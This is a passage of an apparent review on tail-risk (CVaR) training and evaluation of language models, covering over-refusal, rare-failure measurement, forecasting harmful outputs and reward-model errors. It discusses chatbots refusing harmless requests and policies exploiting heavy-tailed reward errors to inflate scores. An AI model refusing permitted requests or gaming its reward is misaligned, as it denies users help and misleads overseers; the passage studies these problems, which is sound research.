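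### Testing the claim of no cost

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to follow instructions, then trained versions of it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. One model judged which of two responses people would prefer, and another scored how harmful each was. In the main tests, a response won only if it was both preferred and less harmful.

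The opponents were the starting model at five levels of randomness and three chat models from other families. The table shows the win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each test set. In the conflict set, the preferred response wasn't the safer one. The look-ahead versions take a trial step before each update.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
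| Average | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Average, look-ahead | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, level 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, level 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| Entropic, level 5, look-ahead | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
| CVaR at 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
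| CVaR at 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

On random prompts, the best risk-trained policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the average objective in the first row. But each result comes from only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen prompts. If the two errors are independent, the 10-point difference has an error of about 15.5 points. All the policies answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but the table doesn't include one.

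Only the entropic version at level 10 beat the first row on all four test sets. Of the other four risk-trained versions, three scored below the first row on severe harm and all four did on mild harm. The look-ahead version still beat its own look-ahead baseline on every test set. Averaged over the four sets, entropic training at level 10 improved CVaR at 25% by 5.0 points over the first row, and the other versions improved it by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Judging the method by the best of five versions, chosen after seeing the results, overstates how well it works.

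The paper also divides CVaR at 25% by the mean to show how far performance drops on hard prompts. Averaged over the test sets, this ratio rose from 65.6% to 69.7% with entropic training at level 10. A higher ratio alone is weak evidence about average performance, because a fall in the mean also raises the ratio.

A bigger problem is that the average-trained policies in the table sampled one opponent response at a time, while the risk-trained policies sampled eight, which makes the training signal less noisy whatever the objective. In an appendix, Horwitz and colleagues compare policies that all used eight samples and find the risk-trained and average-trained ones "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts, so the 10-point gain may come mostly from the extra samples. The severe-harm prompts give better evidence that risk training improves the tail. On those prompts, the risk-trained policies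 had fewer very low win rates than average-trained policies that also used eight samples.

The objective also guarded against a different tail, the opponent's most difficult responses to a prompt, while the table measures performance on the most difficult prompts. Better results on hard prompts would therefore be an indirect benefit of the objective. They might also come from how the training data was sampled, because the risk-trained policies learned from batches with at least four examples from every level of harm.

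The evidence on average performance is inconsistent. According to the main text, entropic and CVaR training matched or beat average training on preference in head-to-head comparisons on random prompts, and improved safety by 1 to 3 points. In the appendix, however, the highest mean results for safety and for combined wins came from average training with eight samples and from a method that weights harmful prompts more heavily. If the appendix is right, entropic and CVaR training did sacrifice some average performance on those measures.

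Two of the opponents were also so random that every policy beat them on nearly every prompt, so comparisons with them could hardly show a loss in average performance. And the risk-trained policies moved slightly further from the starting model than comparable average-trained ones, so the experiment didn't compare policies at the same KL divergence.

### Consistency or lost variety?

The risk-trained policies were much more consistent across responses to the same prompt. The variance of their win rates was about a third to a fifth of the variance for two baselines, the starting model and a published Nash-trained model, and was also lower than for average-trained policies with eight samples. Horwitz and colleagues see this as a benefit because a user who asks twice is less likely to get one good answer and one bad one.

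A ceiling effect may account for part of the difference. If each comparison is either a win or a loss, the variance is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.05 at 95%. Raising the win rate from 50% to 90% or 95% would reduce the variance by a factor of about three to five, even without any preference for consistency.

Lower variance in win rates also doesn't necessarily mean less varied writing. Four stories can each win 80% of the time whether they are all different or all the same. To find out whether users lose useful variety, researchers would have to compare the content of the responses, for instance by counting how many different valid answers a policy gives. This matters because penalising risk over opponents' responses can favour an answer with no special strengths over several distinctive ones, as in the example of the bland style.

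### Where a cost is visible

Simulated robots and vehicles give clearer evidence of a trade-off, because researchers can measure both reward and safety directly. *BCPPO* (2026) compares a tail-aware training method with several others in 175 training runs on five tasks. In 13 of 30 comparisons, the tail-aware method did at least as well on both reward and the safety tail, and better on at least one. In the other 17, one method had the higher reward and the other had the safer tail. On two walking tasks, the other methods often earned more reward but had a worse tail.

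Losing some average performance can be worthwhile if the worst outcomes are bad enough. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined policies that kept their average safety cost within a budget. On three navigation tasks, the average safety cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times that budget. Attempts to control this tail without losing reward had mixed results across eight navigation and locomotion tasks. These findings show that the trade-off can exist, but they don't measure its size for language models.

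The losses in average performance seen in language models are smaller. Chittepu and colleagues found a slightly worse average harm score in their experiment, and Liu and colleagues found an uncertain loss on film reviews in theirs.

### Refusing harmless requests

An overcautious chatbot may refuse safe requests. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. The model's answer scores 8 in 98% of samples, but in the other 2% it contains a serious mistake and scores −10. A refusal always scores 2. Answering has a mean score of 7.64, so the average objective favours it. The CVaR of answering is 4.4 at the 10% level, which still favours answering, but only 0.8 at the 5% level, where the policy should refuse. As $\alpha$ decreases, the best policy switches from answering to refusing at $\alpha=6\%$, and the mean score falls by 5.64 points.

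Whether this loss in average performance is necessary depends on what else the model can do. If it can check the dose and give a slightly less fluent answer that always scores 7, CVaR favours that answer at either level. Refusal is attractive when the model can't reliably give a careful answer, or hasn't learned to.

There is little direct evidence on whether tail training causes over-refusal. Liu and colleagues warn that excessive caution can reduce helpfulness or variety in casual conversation and creative writing, but they give this as a reason to make caution adjustable, not as an experimental finding. Horwitz and colleagues had no separate test set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In their main measure, a response wins only if it is less harmful than its rival, which can favour a refusal if the judge also prefers it. A policy could therefore do well in their tests and still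 refuse ordinary questions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure how much caution lowers average performance, researchers could train versions of one model with CVaR at 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The 100% version would be a natural control, because CVaR at 100% is the mean. Every version should get the same prompts, the same number of sampled responses, the same amount of compute and equally careful tuning. The researchers should also repeat each training run several times and compare the resulting policies at the same KL divergence.

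The tests would need many more than 100 prompts. Suppose the difference between two policies' win rates has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. With 100 prompts, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.6 points, but it would need about 3,100 prompts to have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference. The prompts should include everyday requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous, so that the researchers can count needless refusals and check whether the answers have become less varied.

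Researchers who train with a tail objective should report both the mean training score and the mean of fresh human ratings. If the tail objective lowers both compared with training on the average, the loss in average performance is real. If it lowers the training score but raises the human ratings, the reward model was probably wrong about the responses it scored highest. If it raises both, training on the average had not reached the highest average score it could, and the researchers should try to improve that training before they credit the gain to the tail objective.

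## How to specify and measure a tail

A developer training on a tail has to decide what it consists of, how large it should be, which score determines what belongs in it, and whose attitude to risk it should reflect. Each decision can change which policy looks safest, and the most cautious choices leave very little data for training or testing.

### Worst prompts and worst-served users

Imagine two users, Ann and Bob, who ask medical and legal questions equally often. A developer notices that medical answers score worse and retrains the model to improve them.

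| | Ann, medical | Ann, legal | Bob, medical | Bob, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| After | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The average medical score rises from 4 to 6 and the average legal score falls from 7 to 6, so the score on the worst kind of question rises by two points. The overall mean rises from 5.5 to 6. But Ann was already the worse-served user, and her score falls from 5 to 4. A developer who tracked only the mean and the worst kind of question would miss her loss. Measuring the tail across users would reveal it without any group labels.

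The choice of unit also changes how large a problem appears. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users and how many messages show signs of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
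| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, even though the message figure for suicide also covers implicit signs. Some dangers don't show up in single conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation hints at harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about such hints. An evaluator who sampled single conversations would probably score both as ordinary.

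### Choosing the fraction

A tail objective can turn out to be the average in disguise. If an acceptable response scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the policy fails with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)$$

With pass-or-fail scores, CVaR never reverses the mean's ranking of policies, but it sometimes loses information. At $\alpha=10\%$, a policy that fails 2% of the time has a CVaR of 0.8, and one that fails 1% of the time has a CVaR of 0.9. These values are the mean on a different scale, so the order is the same. Policies that fail 20% and 90% of the time both get 0, although the second is far worse.

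Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that, for tasks with several steps, CVaR moves exactly with the mean if the chance of scoring below the top score is less than $\alpha$. A developer who wants CVaR to behave differently from the mean needs scores that separate minor lapses from disasters, and an $\alpha$ smaller than the share of outcomes below the top score.

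A flat tail can also stop training. The basic CVaR update weights each response by how far it falls below the quantile. If 20% of responses score 0 and $\alpha$ is 10%, the quantile is also 0, so every failure gets a weight of zero. The update excludes the successes, so the model learns nothing. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this deadlock.

The right fraction $\alpha$ also depends on how often people use the model. With a million conversations a day, the worst 0.01% is a hundred conversations, and CVaR averages over all of them. If even one disaster would be unacceptable, $\alpha$ has to shrink as use grows.

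### Counting rare failures

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations will contain about ten failures. The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly the square root of its mean, so the relative error is $\sqrt{10}/10$, or about 32%. If a developer finds exactly ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400.

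Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about a million conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new policy has halved the failure rate, the developer needs roughly 470,000 conversations with each policy. Smaller tests can be falsely reassuring, since a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain no failures 37% of the time.

Training provides even fewer tail samples, since the worst 1% of a batch of 128 responses is one or two responses. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) suggests that the high variance of such small-batch estimates is a likely reason CVaR training fails with deep neural networks. Its algorithm starts by optimising the mean and gradually samples difficult examples more often.

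Another remedy is to fit a curve to the extreme scores instead of averaging the few that fall in the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) compares the two approaches over four training runs, with a tail of one outcome in a thousand. The two approaches differed clearly early on but reached similar levels of risk after about 20 of the 50 rounds. Extreme outcomes weren't especially prominent in that experiment, so fitting a curve might help more where they are.

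### When false alarms outnumber real cases

To count failures, a developer also has to recognise them. Suppose 0.07% of a million users are in a mental health crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It finds 630 of the 700 people in crisis but also flags 9,993 others, so only about 6% of the people it flags are in crisis. If 0.15% of users were in crisis, that share would be about 12%.

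If the developer knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the total for false alarms, but a small error in those rates can change the result a lot. If the developer assumes that the detector wrongly flags 1% of people and the actual rate is 1.05%, the corrected estimate of prevalence is 0.13% instead of 0.07%.

OpenAI acknowledges both difficulties in its announcement, warning that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly and that detecting a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false positives. The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 0.07% and 0.15% might be.

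Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 74% agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. A single clinician would then mark about 16% of responses as undesirable even if only 1% actually were.

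To get enough cases, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92% of the time by automated scoring, compared with 27% for its predecessor. Failures fell by 89% on this test, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. Difficult tests are a more efficient way to compare models, but they can't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

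OpenAI's later figures, from May 2026, also come from difficult cases. In long conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish new prevalence estimates with these figures.

### Sampling where failures begin

If a task has several steps, an evaluator may learn more by testing the steps separately. Suppose a language model answers a financial question and then reviews its own answer several times. The worst errors may begin with a review prompt that appears in one run in a thousand. The evaluator can write that prompt and sample many replies to it, instead of repeating the whole task until the prompt appears.

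Tail-influence sampling, the method that Bourigault and colleagues propose, decides how many samples each step should get. A small pilot study provides a rough model of what each step leads to. From this the algorithm calculates $\sigma_g$, which measures how much the random outcome of step $g$ changes the estimated CVaR of the whole task. With $n_g$ samples of each step, the expected squared error is approximately

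$$\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

and it is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. If two steps have influences of 1 and 3, splitting 100 samples equally gives an error of $1/50+9/50=0.20$. Giving them 25 and 75 samples reduces it to 0.16.

The influence can differ greatly between steps whose scores have the same mean and variance. For example, ten equally common steps might all have scores with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36. At the first step, the score is 0 a tenth of the time and 5/9 otherwise. At the other nine, it is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. For CVaR at 10%, the quantile is 1/3, and only the first step can produce a lower score. Taking nearly all the samples at that step reduces the expected squared error to about a tenth of what equal sampling gives.

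The pilot may miss a rare disaster and so assign too few samples to the step that causes it. A safer version averages the pilot's recommended shares of samples with shares based on how often each step occurs. With enough data, its squared error is at most twice that of the ideal allocation. In tests on financial questions that each took six calls to a language model, complete runs at the same cost had 2.4 to 3.4 times the squared error of the safer version.

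The method only works if the evaluator can recreate each intermediate step. It also misses kinds of failure that weren't in the original list of steps and outcomes.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt can be dangerous even if the model refuses it every time in the test, so for each prompt they measure the probability $p$ that the model produces a particular harmful output. They then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest prompts.

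If $p$ is the riskiest prompt's chance of producing harmful instructions, then in many cases $-\log(-\log p)$ rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. The chance has gone from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.6% and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

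The researchers forecast three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest probability of a harmful output on any one prompt. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which that probability exceeds a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers every prompt once. These measures can rank models differently. Over 100,000 prompts, a model with a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each has a worst-query risk of only 0.001% but an aggregate risk of 63%. A model that fails half the time on one prompt and never on the others has a risk of 50% on both measures, so it is less safe than the first model by worst-query risk but safer by aggregate risk.

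They tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by much more. An alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

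Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. A smaller test sampled 100 or more full answers to each prompt and checked whether they contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases in this test, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts resemble test prompts, which may not hold once attackers adapt to a model's defences.

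### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecast can also fail because the test contains none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. When a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these, no method of extrapolating from the test results will help.

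In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this problem with real user prompts to chatbots that had been labelled for toxicity. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They solve this by changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In each round of training, the algorithm splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to the riskiest test prompts, extends the line and compares this forecast with the riskiest prompts in the simulated deployment. It uses the forecast error as the training loss. A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous on ordinary prompts, so the algorithm uses only the parts of the update that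 lower a prompt's risk.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. The training cut the squared forecast error on new prompts about 60-fold, while training the model directly to reduce its risk cut it less than sixfold. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The training cut the error 14-fold, about as much as training for higher reward did. With the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method typically cut the error about threefold.

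The 60-fold result is impressive, but Schwarzer and Niekum designed the password task so that small test sets would usually miss the riskiest kinds of prompt. The training set has to include those kinds, or the loss can't reflect the error they cause. An accurate forecast lets a developer decide against releasing a model if the forecast is too high, but it doesn't make the model safe.

### When the extreme scores are mistakes

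All these methods need a trustworthy score for extreme outcomes, where reward models have the least evidence. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and score −5, while another 1% are good but score −20 by mistake. CVaR at 1% will then be computed entirely from good responses, and training will target those instead of the harmful ones.

The danger depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, responses with extremely high scores are no better on average than any others, because their scores are high due to error. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper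 limit, selecting for higher scores raises quality without limit. The same reasoning applies to extremely low scores, so under heavy-tailed errors a very low score is weak evidence that a response is bad.

Ordinary RLHF has a related weakness, because the KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting such errors. Suppose the reference policy has a probability of $e^{-\sqrt t}$ of producing a response that scores above $t$. A new policy could produce a response with a score of a million once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behave as before. Its mean score would rise by 10, but the KL divergence would be only

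$$10^{-5}\,\log\frac{10^{-5}}{e^{-1000}}\approx 0.01$$

If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is light-tailed, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails a policy can achieve any mean score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its true quality may be no better than the reference policy's.

Tests of two reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for sequences of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original policy but would gain only about 0.02 points. This is reassuring for those models, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers think real errors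 probably aren't independent of quality.

Researchers have since tried changing the penalty or the reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives a much larger penalty for making very rare responses common. In the example with a score of a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]\approx 977$, compared with 0.01 for KL. The paper proves that this penalty prevents the score from being inflated without limit for a broad class of heavy tails, including the one in this example, but the penalty doesn't correct the errors in the score.

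*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) further trains reward models to be pessimistic so that they don't overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the pessimistic scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas policies trained on the original scores did much worse without it. However, pessimism could cause a different problem for CVaR, because an unfamiliar but good response that gets a low score may displace a harmful one from the tail.

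### A network defence that did worse

Training on the tail of one score may not reduce the failures that people care about. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained five AI agents to defend a simulated company network. One version learned only from the tenth of episodes with the lowest total reward in each batch, which is a single episode if the batch has fewer than 20. Silva counted an episode as catastrophic if its average level of security alerts exceeded 8.

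| Policy | Mean reward | Mean of worst tenth | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −3,937 | −6,226 | 0.015 |
| CVaR training | −5,131 | −6,509 | 0.090 |
| Ordinary training, graph-based network | −3,979 | −5,864 | 0.035 |
| Graph-based network with limits on disruptive actions | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0.000 |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0.000 |

CVaR training had six times ordinary training's rate of catastrophic episodes and did slightly worse on the tail it was meant to improve. Silva's explanation is that the agents hadn't yet experienced enough varied episodes for the method to learn from. But each method was run only once, with 100 episodes for CVaR training and 200 for ordinary training. Other methods that ran once for 100 episodes had catastrophe rates between 0 and 0.12, so the difference may be weak evidence about CVaR itself.

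The two measures of the tail disagree in the table. The policy with limits on disruptive actions had no catastrophic episodes, but its reward tail was much worse than that of either version of ordinary training. Doing nothing also led to no catastrophic episodes, which suggests that the alert level is a poor measure of damage. A developer would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe before using either measure to choose a policy.

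### Whose attitude to risk?

However well the tail is measured, someone still has to decide how cautious a model should be. The choice of $\alpha$ also raises Thoma's moral proxy problem, which is whether a machine should act for its user or for the designer who sets many machines at once. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to design AI agents that act with little supervision. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool aims for good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within narrow limits.

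The choice partly depends on whether people value caution for its own sake. A cautious saver's financial adviser might secretly gamble with the saver's pension and win. If the saver sees caution only as a way of ending up with enough money, the adviser has taken nothing from them, which favours a tool. If they object to the gamble itself, the profit doesn't make up for it, which favours a proxy.

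Several arrangements fall between these extremes. An agent could copy its user's attitude except where that attitude is reckless, or start from a default attitude and adapt partway towards the user's. A developer could also set the level of caution separately for each use, so that an agent takes fewer risks with investments than with restaurant bookings.

Another option is to let users choose from a menu of outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to a table that the broker Charles Schwab published for ordinary investors. Between 1970 and 2014, a conservative portfolio would have turned \$10,000 into about \$390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have reached about \$892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Many users could choose between outcomes described this way, though few could choose a sensible $\alpha$. A developer with an adjustable model, such as the one Liu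 and colleagues trained, could show users the average score and the score of the worst tenth of responses at each setting.

A proxy agent needs to know more about its user's attitude to risk, which is hard to measure. In one well-known set of experiments with lotteries, between 56% and 81% of participants were averse to risk, so a risk-neutral agent would misrepresent most of them. But more precise measurements of a person's attitude vary with the method and context, so an agent might copy a preference that the user showed in one kind of test but wouldn't recognise elsewhere.

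### Risks to other people

Users can reasonably decide how much risk to take with their own money, but not how much danger to impose on others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes a rule about such danger that works like a tail criterion stated in words. Claude should not give real help with making chemical or biological weapons, even to someone who probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high. The answer therefore depends on the most dangerous person who might be asking, even if such a person is unlikely.

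The constitution also warns against refusing reasonable requests because of "possible but highly unlikely harms". The two instructions fit together if we imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose one response for all of them. Suppose answering benefits each honest sender by 1 and leads each malicious sender to cause harm of $h$. Refusing is better when the malicious share exceeds

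$$\frac{1}{1+h}$$

The threshold is one sender in ten when $h=9$ and one in a million when $h=999{,}999$. No single value of $\alpha$ could cover both requests, because the threshold depends on how bad the harm is. The calculation is also an ordinary average over senders, so a rule that sounds like a tail criterion can come from maximising the mean.

Developers also have to compare the threshold with the right group of senders. The constitution advises Claude to be more willing to share sensitive medical information if a business says Claude is working with medical teams in intensive care, and more cautious about sharing the same information if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. But for the most dangerous requests, a developer can't tell from even a good description of the users whether one in a million is malicious. Estimating that share by counting would require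 tens of millions of requests and a nearly perfect way of recognising malice.
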